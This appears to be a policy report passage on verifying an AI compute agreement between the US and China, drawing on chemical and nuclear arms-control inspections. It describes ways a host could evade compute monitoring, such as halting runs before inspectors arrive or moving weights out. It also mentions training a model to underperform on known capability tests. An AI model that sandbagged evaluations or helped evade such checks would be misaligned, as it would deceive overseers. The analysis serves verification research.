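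The superpowers also negotiated when neither expected to win the nuclear arms race. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it left both with no missiles of that type and with roughly equal long-range forces. Daley warns that there may be no such balance in AI. Even a small imbalance can make openness seem unfair. During the New START talks, Russia objected to sharing data from missile tests because it was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones. Under the example agreement, the country that trained more large models would likewise have to disclose more.

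## Managed access: inspecting a site while protecting its secrets

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit only the sites on an agreed list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned all chemical weapons since 1997, lets any member state request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The United States proposed these "challenge inspections" in 1984, with no right of refusal, three years before it backed away from similar inspections for missiles. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a critical look at the convention's first two years, calls the proposal "nothing short of revolutionary". The final treaty kept the idea but added managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Negotiators knew that a request might name a nuclear weapons plant or a command centre, so their rules are a reasonable starting point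 for a classified data centre.

### From request to report

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the full procedure, which is Part X of the convention's Verification Annex. A state that suspects a violation sends a request to the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The request must specify the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion.

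The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can then stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members object. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), that takes 31 votes, and the state facing inspection cannot vote. The rule was a compromise between the United States, which had opposed any veto, and other governments, which wanted protection against frivolous requests.

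The inspection team cannot include citizens of the requesting state or the host. The requesting state may send an observer, who can stay in touch with that state's embassy but sees only what the host permits.

Much of the timetable concerns the perimeter, the line around the area that inspectors may enter. The requesting state draws this line at least 10 metres outside any building. A host that objects can propose another perimeter, but it must contain the whole requested area. The host can therefore keep inspectors further away during the talks, but it cannot exclude any building in that area. If the talks fail, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the host must still give access within the original one.

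| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Executive Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after the request |
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
| Host begins logging vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country |
| Host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | Within 24 hours of arrival |
| Team reaches the site | Within 36 hours of arrival |
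| Perimeter talks end | Within 72 hours of reaching the site |
| Team gets access | Within 108 hours of arrival |
| Inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | Within 72 hours of the team's return |
| Draft final report goes to the host | Within 20 days of the inspection |
| Final report | Within 30 days of the inspection |

While they wait outside, the inspectors can take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can also check departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. The final report covers what they found and how fully the host cooperated.

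If inspectors give only the minimum notice, the host can lawfully keep them out of an undeclared site for five days after learning its location. Inspectors get into declared sites sooner. They must arrive within 24 hours of entering the country, and they enter most of these sites after a briefing of no more than three hours.

### What the host may hide, and what it owes in return

Part X lists measures a host may take to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals the convention lists. Under "random selective access", the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of areas within a building, and the rest stay closed. In exceptional cases, the host can admit only individual inspectors to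 certain parts of the site.

In return, the host must allow as much access as it can and may not use national security to conceal a violation. If it refuses full access to something, it has to make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion another way. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, collect only relevant facts and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant.

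A host can make every reasonable effort and still leave the inspectors unconvinced. The inspectors then report how much access they got. The Executive Council reviews the report, considers whether the host broke the convention, and can act if it did. But if the host kept important areas closed, the council may have little more evidence than the inspectors had. Some of this weakness was deliberate. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (1996), the convention was left imperfect in places to protect American military interests.

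### Trial inspections at secret sites

Britain tested these ideas before the treaty existed. Over two years, it ran six practice inspections at government sites to see whether it could demonstrate compliance without revealing its secrets (Hansard 1990). *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990), written by an adviser to the British delegation at the treaty talks, reports that inspectors in the early trials had to argue for each small increase in access. When a building they had argued to enter turned out to be empty, they became more suspicious. The British devised random selective access in response.

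At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors pick 20% of the bunkers to inspect. Some of these contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while staff covered the sensitive parts, and checks on people going in and out confirmed that nobody was removing anything. The team never got an overall picture of what the station held.

Another site designed and made nuclear weapon components. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to eight (20%) to visit. The hosts covered much of what was in those zones, but each covered object or area was too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. Although one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, the team could not work out what the building was for, or what materials it handled and in what quantities.

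If a host had hidden something in one of forty zones, inspectors who opened eight would miss it 80% of the time. If it had used five zones, they would find at least one about 69% of the time. Cooper's conclusion that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them is therefore too strong. Still, a 20% risk of exposure might deter a host, and it is close to the 23% that removed the expected gain from cheating in the earlier worked example. The trials provide better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching cheats, since their stated aims did not include finding a real violation.

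The American trials were less reassuring. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, analysed mock inspections at sites that included nuclear and rocket-motor plants and found that inspectors could readily learn classified information. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes one experiment in which a team collected samples only outside a rocket propellant plant, and laboratory analysis still revealed classified ingredients. In 1990, a Monsanto engineer who did not know the company's herbicide plant in Louisiana posed as an inspector to spy on it, and worked out some of the production process by looking around and reading plant records.

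The US government replied that the engineer had two and a half days for spying, no other duties and unusually little supervision. It also argued that the final treaty's protective measures had largely dealt with the weaknesses found in the Livermore study. The committee was not fully persuaded and thought some loss of secrets likely. It noted that hosts can restrict the analysis of samples from inside the site, but the treaty expressly lets inspectors take samples at the perimeter.

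The British and American results are compatible. Covers and random choice worked well against people looking at objects, while the worst American leak came from soil samples that experts could study later in a laboratory. At a data centre, the closest equivalent to those samples would be detailed power readings and usage logs, so the host would have more reason to worry about the data inspectors took away than about what they saw on site.

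Preparing well for inspections takes a lot of work. By 1994 the Pentagon's inspection agency had spent nearly 5,000 working days on field exercises and mock inspections. The Pentagon also kept a database of government sites and over 11,000 contractors so that it could warn and help a site within hours. American forces were still practising in 2018, when about 65 people took part in a week-long exercise at a chemical defence site in Utah (U.S. Army, *Dugway exercise prepares U.S. for chemical treaty challenge*, 2018). *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports a British official's view that every building can allow some form of access if its staff prepare carefully.

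### Limits in American law

The U.S. law implementing the convention adds its own restrictions. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team. The president can reject an inspector, and no court can review the decision. Inspectors cannot see research, personnel or financial data unless the convention requires it, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. A separate provision in the U.S. Code (2011) bars international inspections of Department of Energy sites, including the nuclear weapons laboratories, unless there is a certification that Restricted Data is safe.

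The broadest restriction lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. Smithson argues that this cancels the United States' duty to accept inspections anywhere on its territory. Clinton administration officials called the clause boilerplate or said that nobody would ever use it. The Senate committee had already concluded that managed access would let the United States keep inspectors out of much or all of a facility if national security required it. But managed access requires the host to offer other proof of compliance, which a president who refuses the whole inspection does not provide.

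Smithson reports that two countries told the head of the OPCW they would copy the American ban on sending samples abroad. In routine inspections, Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments for less sampling almost word for word. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, predicted that the exemptions would backfire when another country turned down an American request.

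If Congress attached the same clauses to the example agreement, a president could close any classified data centre to inspectors, and China would presumably claim the same right. A rule against sending samples abroad would hinder inspections less, because inspectors could analyse usage logs inside the host country if both sides trusted the equipment.

To inspect a private data centre, the government must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. To help obtain one, China might have to supply evidence that would satisfy an American judge, which could expose a source. No warrant is needed at a site the government owns and runs, because the government can give consent itself.

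### Why no state has asked for one

By 2002, five years after the convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, and none is publicly known to have done so since. Yet the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, but member states dealt with Syria through other procedures.

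Tucker points to politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The chance of a clear result is also modest. Tucker thinks inspectors are more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies than chemical-filled shells. If they found nothing, the accuser would have strengthened the accused state's case. Logistics can also get in the way. In a fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew to the country could each take only ten per flight, and there was no dedicated budget for the trip.

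It is hard to tell whether the unused right to request a challenge inspection has deterred violations or lost its force. Some officials at the time feared that it would lose all credibility if nobody exercised it soon. States would probably be even more reluctant to request inspections under an agreement between two rivals, because every request would be a direct accusation by the other superpower. The United States and China could reduce this problem by giving each side a few visits a year that need no accusation, as START did, and keeping challenge inspections for urgent cases.

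### Inside a classified data centre

Suppose the United States has declared a military data centre with 64,000 GB200-generation chips, in about 890 racks of 72 chips each, and says the chips run many small classified jobs. China suspects that they are working together on one undeclared training run, which at this size could reach 10^27 operations in 90 days, and asks the joint secretariat for an inspection.

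The convention's rules would need some changes. If the secretariat could act only with both governments' approval, the United States would have a veto. The parties could instead adopt the convention's principle that an inspection goes ahead unless enough members object, which here would mean both. They would also have to decide who inspects. The convention's ban on citizens of either state would rule out Americans and Chinese, who include many of the people who know this hardware best. The missile treaties let each side send its own inspectors.

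Under the convention's timetable for declared sites, the team could enter the site 39 hours after the minimum notice period began. The host might divide the site as follows.

| Part of the site | What the host does | What inspectors can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Screens, papers and labels that name projects | Removes or covers them | Nothing |
| Racks | Lets inspectors count them all and open a random sample | Whether the number, type and serial numbers of the chips match the declaration |
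| Network cables | Shows how they connect the racks | How many chips could easily work on one job |
| Power and cooling | Shows capacity and past meter readings | The most computing the site could do, and when it was busy |
| Job records | Shows each job's start, end and number of chips, with names blacked out | Whether any job was large enough to declare, if the records are honest |
| Code, training data and weights | Keeps them closed | Nothing |

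If the host would not let inspectors see what the chips were running, it would have to give them other proof that it was complying. British hosts showed that each covered object was too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. The host of a data centre could try something similar by dividing its chips into groups with no fast connection between them. A group of 640 chips would need about two and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check this separation by examining the cables, without knowing anything about the programs.

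This would not suit every site, because some lawful military work may need larger groups. Developers can also train a model over slower connections if they accept some loss of efficiency. The host could instead offer logs of chip use that it cannot alter, but this would require special devices in or near the chips.

### How many racks to open

Inspectors could check a random sample of the 890 racks instead of opening all of them. If a share d of the racks differs from the declaration, the chance that n randomly chosen racks all look correct is roughly (1 − d)^n. If 5% of the racks are wrong, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If 1% are wrong, inspectors need to check 299 for the same chance. These samples are large enough for a site of any size, but a small site needs somewhat fewer. This site would need about 250 if 1% of its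 racks were wrong.

The right sample size depends on how much computing a cheater could do with the false racks. Here, 5% of the site is about 3,200 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about six months. With 1% of the site, this would take two and a half years. If 10^26 were the threshold, opening 59 racks per visit would be sensible, and opening 250 would probably be excessive. At 20 minutes per rack, one team could open 59 in about 20 hours, while 250 would take almost all of the 84 hours the convention allows.

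Random selection works better here than it did in the British bunkers, because sampling is good at detecting cheating that needs many similar items, and large training runs need many chips. Inspectors who opened 20% of the racks, or 178 of the 890, would have about an 87% chance of finding a discrepancy if nine racks had one, and would almost certainly find one if 45 did. Opening 20% of the bunkers would give them only a 20% chance of finding a single object hidden in one of them.

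All of this assumes that inspectors recognise a discrepancy when they see it. If they noticed only half of the false racks they opened, they would need to open 119 racks instead of 59 for the 5% case. If they could not recognise any, no sample would be large enough. The inspectors also have to choose the racks themselves, and someone has to watch the chosen racks until the inspectors open them.

An honest host's declaration may also contain errors, because technicians replace failed chips and move servers, and the paperwork may lag behind. If 1% of the host's racks differed from the declaration, a sample of 59 would turn up at least one of them about 45% of the time. The United States, citing safety, would not let OPCW inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent. Smithson reports that officials privately admitted the weights would have revealed inaccuracies in the American declaration,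 which assumed that every container was full to its nominal level. An AI agreement would need a margin for such errors and a way to explain them before they led to accusations.

### What a host can change before inspectors arrive

Chemical weapons work leaves traces in soil, in pipes and on walls, and a host may not be able to remove them all in five days. A training run is much easier to hide, because an operator can stop it in minutes and start something harmless. The weights of a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. The operator could send them over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, or have someone carry them out on a pocket-sized drive, since Part X exempts people leaving the site from inspection. The notice period that protects unrelated secrets is therefore also long enough to hide the violation. Old electricity readings would survive,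 especially at the power company, but they would show only that the chips had been busy, not what they had been running. Counting chips would not help either, because every rack could match the declaration while the whole site was being used for a forbidden run.

At an undeclared site, the hardware is the evidence. Racks for 64,000 chips weigh well over 1,000 tonnes, so trucking them away would be conspicuous, and the power supply and cooling equipment would still be there afterwards. A smaller cluster is more worrying because it is easier to remove. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers weighing roughly 160 tonnes, which about a dozen lorries could carry. Under the convention's timetable, nobody has to record departing vehicles for at least the first 24 hours after the host learns the location, and the host then keeps the log until the inspectors arrive. An AI agreement would need shorter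 notice, or satellite monitoring of the site from the moment of the request.

A challenge inspection could be quite good at confirming that a hidden cluster exists, provided that intelligence had found the right building. To verify past activity at a declared site, inspectors would need a record that the host could not rewrite, most obviously a sealed log. If devices recorded chip use continuously and any tampering left a mark, the host could no longer hide a run by stopping it when notice of an inspection arrived, because the run would already be in the log. Inspectors would then visit mainly to check the devices and compare a sample of racks with their logs.

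Sealed logs would also make sampling more useful. Inspectors who open a rack can see whether its logging device is missing or has a broken seal, but not whether the rack ran a forbidden program last week. To keep a large run out of the logs, a host would have to tamper with thousands of chips, and a sample of a few dozen racks would probably expose the tampering.

The logs would have to reveal little else, or the host would be handing over the equivalent of those soil samples from the rocket plant. Cost may be less of an obstacle. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost at most about as much as the inspections states already accept to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That estimate covers staff and interruptions to the sites, but not developing the devices. The devices would also have to be in place before a dispute began, since a log that starts when the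 inspectors arrive cannot show what the chips did earlier.

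## Information barriers: measuring a secret object and reporting one result

The inspecting state has to trust that a sealed log of chip use is accurate, and the host has to trust that the log reveals little else. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. If two states agreed to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a container was a real warhead, because a host could otherwise hand over a fake and keep the weapon. But the measurements that best identify a warhead also reveal its design, which the host wants to keep from its rival. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the host to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them, which limits what inspectors from those states may learn.

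The missile treaties mostly avoided this problem. Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, notes that New START counted only warheads mounted on missiles, not those in storage. Its inspectors could use a neutron detector to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear really was, but never had to establish that a warhead was genuine. A host had little reason to mount a fake, because it would have counted towards the host's limit, but in a dismantlement treaty the host would gain by offering fakes.

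### Attributes and templates

An attribute check tests whether an object has properties the parties have agreed on, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium. A template check compares measurements of the object with those of a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that attribute checks are weak because the host knows exactly what kinds of cheating will pass. If the threshold is 2 kg of plutonium and a component contains 4 kg, the host can remove almost half and still pass. A template check would probably catch this, but the parties first need a genuine reference warhead, whose measurements are secret.

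Either check can use an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and reports only an agreed result. The simplest kind, as the Norwegian research foundation NORSAR (2012) describes it, compares data from a measuring device with criteria fixed in advance and shows a pass or a fail. If the detector found 3.7 kg of plutonium, the inspector would see only a green light. The parties have to fix the threshold beforehand, because inspectors who could change it between measurements would need only ten answers to narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range.

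### Why each side distrusts the equipment

The host needs certification, the assurance that the device is safe to use and leaks nothing, because a device the inspector supplies might contain a hidden memory or transmitter. The inspector needs authentication, the assurance that the device works as designed and reports accurately, since a green light proves nothing if the host has rigged the device to always show green. The device usually stays with the host between inspections, which gives the host time to tamper with it.

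When one side examines the equipment, the other side trusts it less. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes what would have happened if the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, had supplied a device to measure American and Russian plutonium. Each government would have tested the device using undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have had to make sure nobody had altered it. A government that rejected the device might have refused to explain why, or even to return it.

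One remedy is for both sides to design the equipment together, so that each knows what every part is for. Simple components also help, because it is harder to hide something in a basic circuit than in a modern processor. As a further check, the host could build ten identical units, from which the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A single rigged unit would have a 90% chance of being among the nine, and if the host had rigged all ten, the inspectors would be certain to take rigged units apart. They would still have to recognise the tampering.

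The host can protect itself in the same way against equipment that the inspectors make. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes a procedure in which the inspector manufactures the detectors and the host chooses some at random for destructive tests. This is best done before the inspection, because once an electronic device has measured a real warhead, it may retain secret data and the host may never let it leave.

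### The Trilateral Initiative

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the IAEA could monitor surplus weapons material that was still in classified form. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered confirming that objects were warheads but settled for the easier task of checking that a container held weapons plutonium. Inspectors would not try to establish whether the plutonium was in a warhead or a warhead component.

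The experts first looked for a measurement that could not pick up anything secret, so that inspectors could see all the data. They didn't find one, and chose an attribute check behind an information barrier. It asked three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
3. Is its mass above the threshold agreed for that facility?

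The system answered the first two questions by measuring gamma rays, which each isotope emits at characteristic energies. It estimated the mass by combining gamma-ray data with a neutron count. The prototype was a large box that showed a green or red light for each question and disabled itself if anyone opened it.

The three parties never put the system into use. Shea attributes this to the Bush and Putin administrations being less interested than their predecessors, and quotes the working group's finding that no technical problem prevented it. Mayhew also gives politics as the main reason, but adds that the parties were still debating how to authenticate the equipment when the initiative ended. They had agreed only that all three would design, build and test it together. They had also developed the method only for plutonium, although warheads contain highly enriched uranium too.

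American and Russian laboratories kept working on the prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, which was substantial progress towards certification. But the IAEA, which would have had to rely on the green light, had still not authenticated the device.

### Exercises with invented countries

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so Britain could not share warhead data when the two countries began developing an information barrier together in 2007. They designed it to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that reveals nothing about weapons. According to the UK government, this let the engineers discuss every technical problem freely.

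Norway and Britain also swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a state with nuclear weapons, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without them that sent inspectors. Torland had to show that it was dismantling a weapon while protecting its secrets, and Luvania had to keep track of the weapon throughout (UK government, 2012). In June 2009 the Luvanian team visited a mock dismantlement plant in Norway, where the two countries tried out two prototype barriers. The UK government (2010) calls this the first field test of the technology the two countries had developed.

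The project showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state can design such a device together. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because the two countries were allies and the project had no real warhead design to protect. Work on the barrier continued after 2010, according to the NPT Review Conference's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), and students from six countries took part in exercises on what gives inspectors confidence.

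Authentication can cause friction even between close allies. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain played two nuclear-armed countries that had to agree on equipment and procedures for monitoring warhead dismantlement. Hauck and Russell (2016) describe the exercise in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that friction soon developed, partly because the monitoring team had not expected to justify its authentication checks. Inspectors may have good reason not to explain a check, since the explanation can reveal to the host what kind of tampering they suspect. American and Chinese negotiators would benefit from agreeing in advance on which checks need no explanation.

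### Confirming that a weapon is absent

Showing that a site holds no warheads is easier than showing that an object is a warhead, because an honest host has no warhead there to protect. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested an inspection to confirm the absence of warheads in March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland. In the scenario, states had agreed to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would carry them.

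The inspectors compared the site with the host's diagram and found several structures missing from the diagram. They then examined the contents of two bunkers. According to Podvig, simple methods worked surprisingly well. One inspector could partly lift a closed container, which suggested that it was too light to hold a nuclear weapon. Tapping on it suggested that it was empty.

Inspectors set the radiation alarm threshold at 28 neutron counts, which was the background count of 13 plus four standard deviations (4√13), rounded up. A container with a neutron source gave 4,485 counts. An empty container in the next bunker gave 45, so it failed as well, and the inspectors had to report that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons.

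The extra neutrons had most likely leaked through from the source next door. The inspectors could not move the container, so they had measured the background outside the bunker, where it was almost ten times higher than inside. This raised the alarm threshold, but the false alarm still occurred. A gamma-ray test on another empty container also came close to a false alarm, with 130 counts against a limit of 146.

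The inspectors could investigate because they were allowed to see the counts. An information barrier would have shown them only a red light, which an honest host would have had trouble explaining without revealing the data. In the earlier worked example, a false-alarm rate of 5% was enough to prevent a deal even at the commercial site.

### A match that reveals nothing

An electronic information barrier records the secret and then hides it, so someone may find a way to read or alter the record. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a template check that never records the secret. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

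In this method, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so it needs no electronics. Dense or thick parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving them the negative of that image.

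Suppose a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the beam. Behind a thick part of the warhead it would collect 600, so the host preloads it with 400. Behind a thinner part, another detector would collect 850, so the host preloads that one with 150. After the measurement, every detector in the array shows about 1,000. The inspector sees what an empty beam would have produced, and learns only that the object matches the preload. The inspector can't learn anything from the random variation either, because it is about √1,000, or 32 bubbles, at every detector. If a fake let through enough neutrons to produce 700 bubbles in the first detector, that detector would show 1,100, about three standard deviations too many.

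A dishonest host could try to preload the negative of the fake. The inspector therefore also tests a trusted reference warhead, and decides at random which preloaded array goes with which object. If both arrays match the fake, the reference warhead fails the test. If the host prepares one array for each object, there is a 50% chance that the inspector pairs them the way the host wants. The chance of this happening in all of five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is consistent with the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gives for five rounds.

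The 2014 results were calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then reported an experiment that tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. A matching pattern produced a flat result, with only the expected random variation. The experiment clearly detected three of four altered patterns. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced one steel cube, and the difference was small enough that chance alone would produce one like it about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used no nuclear material and tested the objects from only one angle.

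*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, identified two serious difficulties, one of which is that the inspector needs a reference warhead known to be genuine. Without one, every object could match the reference even if all of them were empty containers. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests obtaining one by picking a weapon at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base, then keeping it under joint guard.

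The other difficulty is that a failed match reveals part of the secret. This might deter a cheat, but it could also happen to an honest host whose warhead was slightly out of position. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show the whole negative. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, and that test would expose secrets too. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the counts no longer form an image, but they are not sure this would remove every clue. They are more positive about the inspector's last-minute random choice, which would also work with other kinds of equipment.

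In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the search for an optimal protocol as unfinished. Information barriers and zero-knowledge checks have worked in trials, but no treaty has made them a routine way to confirm warheads.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear work shows that inspectors can check a classified object while it stays classified. The example agreement would raise questions much like those of the Trilateral Initiative. Whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations is a threshold question, like the one about plutonium mass. A device could report the result without revealing the exact number of operations, the model or its purpose. Both sides would have the same reasons to distrust the device as in the nuclear case, whether it was part of an AI chip or attached to one.

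As at Menzingen, it should be easier to show that something is absent. If a secret building has a power supply too small for a large cluster, the host can let inspectors confirm that without telling them what the building is for.

A warhead has a stable physical signature. Its plutonium will emit the same gamma rays next year, so nuclear inspectors may need only one measurement and a good seal. A training run leaves no such signature in the chips, so a device would have to monitor them continuously.

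An agreement that capped what models can do would be even harder to check this way, because a model's measured abilities depend on the tests. A model may fail a task when given a plain instruction but succeed with better instructions, extra tools or more computing time. A green light would mean only that the model had stayed below the limit on the chosen tests, and a host that knew those tests could train the model to do badly on them. A template check would be easy, since two copies of a model's weights match exactly, but it would not help much. A little further training would break the match, whether or not the model had gained a dangerous ability.

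Mayhew's main lesson from the Trilateral Initiative is that technical work should not wait for political will, which may be gone by the time the equipment is ready. It took 14 years from the start of the Initiative to produce a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials, and AI chips go through several generations in that time.

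## Verification devices on AI chips and their acceptance by militaries

AI has no equivalent yet of the prototype that satisfied Russian security officials, but researchers have described several devices that could do a similar job. In a report for RAND, a US research institute, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) and three on hardware (security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power). Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of these answers need more research. Until that is done, a determined state could probably get around the hardware.

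### Security features inside the chips

A chip with secure boot will start only with system software that an agreed party has approved. Because that software controls the chip, it could make the chip keep records for inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a certificate for each piece of work, using a secret key that the owner cannot read. A certificate might confirm that a model came from particular code and data. If the software also stopped the owner from deleting certificates, inspectors could check them for large runs that the host had not declared.

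Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine secret information without showing it to each other. Each party encrypts its data so that only one agreed program on particular hardware can use it, and the hardware signs the program's output. The program could, for example, count the operations in a training run and report only whether they exceeded 10^26. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially.

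These features give inspectors the fullest view of a chip's work, because the chip itself handles the code and data. But inspectors have to trust the chip. Researchers on small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at H100 prices. Under the example agreement, China would also have to rely on American-designed chips for evidence about American compliance.

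### Taps and sensors outside the chips

A network tap copies data from the cables between chips, servers or racks, and analysts compare a random sample of it with what the host declared. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange partial results to keep working on the same version of the model, whereas many small jobs would keep most of their traffic within small groups of chips. Engineers could add some kinds of tap to existing data centres, but they still have to show that the copied data can rule out every job except the declared one.

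Analog sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. These readings can indicate how hard the chips are working but not whether the work matches the declaration, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-running part of the declared work. The host saves intermediate results from its declared jobs. Computers that the inspecting state trusts then repeat randomly chosen pieces and check whether they get the same results. Matching results confirm that the declared work was real and show roughly how much computing it needed. If the sensors indicate that the chips did much more, the host has to explain the difference.

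The comparison has to be quite precise. If inspectors could account for only 90% of the 10^27 operations that the 64,000-chip site in the earlier example can perform in 90 days, the remaining 10^26 would be enough for an entire forbidden run if that were the threshold. A host could also make its declared jobs look more demanding than they are, so inspectors would need good estimates of how fast an honestly declared job should run on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

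### Where the checking would happen

Taps and re-running both require a place where computers can examine the host's secret data without revealing it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. It still concludes that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though they cannot today.

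In this scheme, the host's chips or network devices produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be used to check the data without revealing it. The host later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. Computers there confirm that it matches the commitments, run the inspecting state's tests on it and release only the results. The tests can also stay secret, which makes it harder for the host to prepare for them.

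With one shared centre, the parties have fewer places to guard, but classified data has to leave the base. A rival could copy the encrypted data and store it until it found a way to break the encryption. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies announced in December 2026 can only make militaries more nervous about this.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a design that keeps all confidential data inside the monitored facility, even when encrypted. The design is meant for existing data centres and uses mostly off-the-shelf parts. Cankaya wants states to be able to install it within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%. The design doesn't need any chip that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own computers, both sets do the same calculation, and no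 result leaves unless the results match. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical components and enclosures, which they can inspect.

### One declared run at a classified site

Cankaya illustrates the system with a single request to a chatbot. A training run is harder to monitor, because the taps have to surround a much larger group of chips, possibly the whole cluster, or else copy far faster traffic inside it. Suppose the United States declares a run of 5 × 10^26 operations at an air-gapped military data centre (one with no outside network connection). The site has 64,000 GB200-generation chips, so the run takes about 45 days. Cankaya's system might be adapted to this case as follows.

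Before the run, Chinese inspectors confirm that the taps cover every cable crossing the boundary around the cluster. American engineers examine the Chinese-made taps and take some spares apart. Both sides inspect the splitters that duplicate the light in the optical cables. The simplest splitters are two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics where anything could be hidden.

During the run, the taps record the data that crosses the boundary, including training data going in and saved copies of the model coming out. They convert it into hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier, and pass on nothing else. American computers check this by recalculating the hashes from their own copy of the data. An American gateway then re-sends the hashes in batches, so a tap can't hide a message in their timing. Cankaya's design would send the hashes to the inspecting state outside the facility.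 At an air-gapped site, a sealed Chinese recorder in a guarded room could store them instead.

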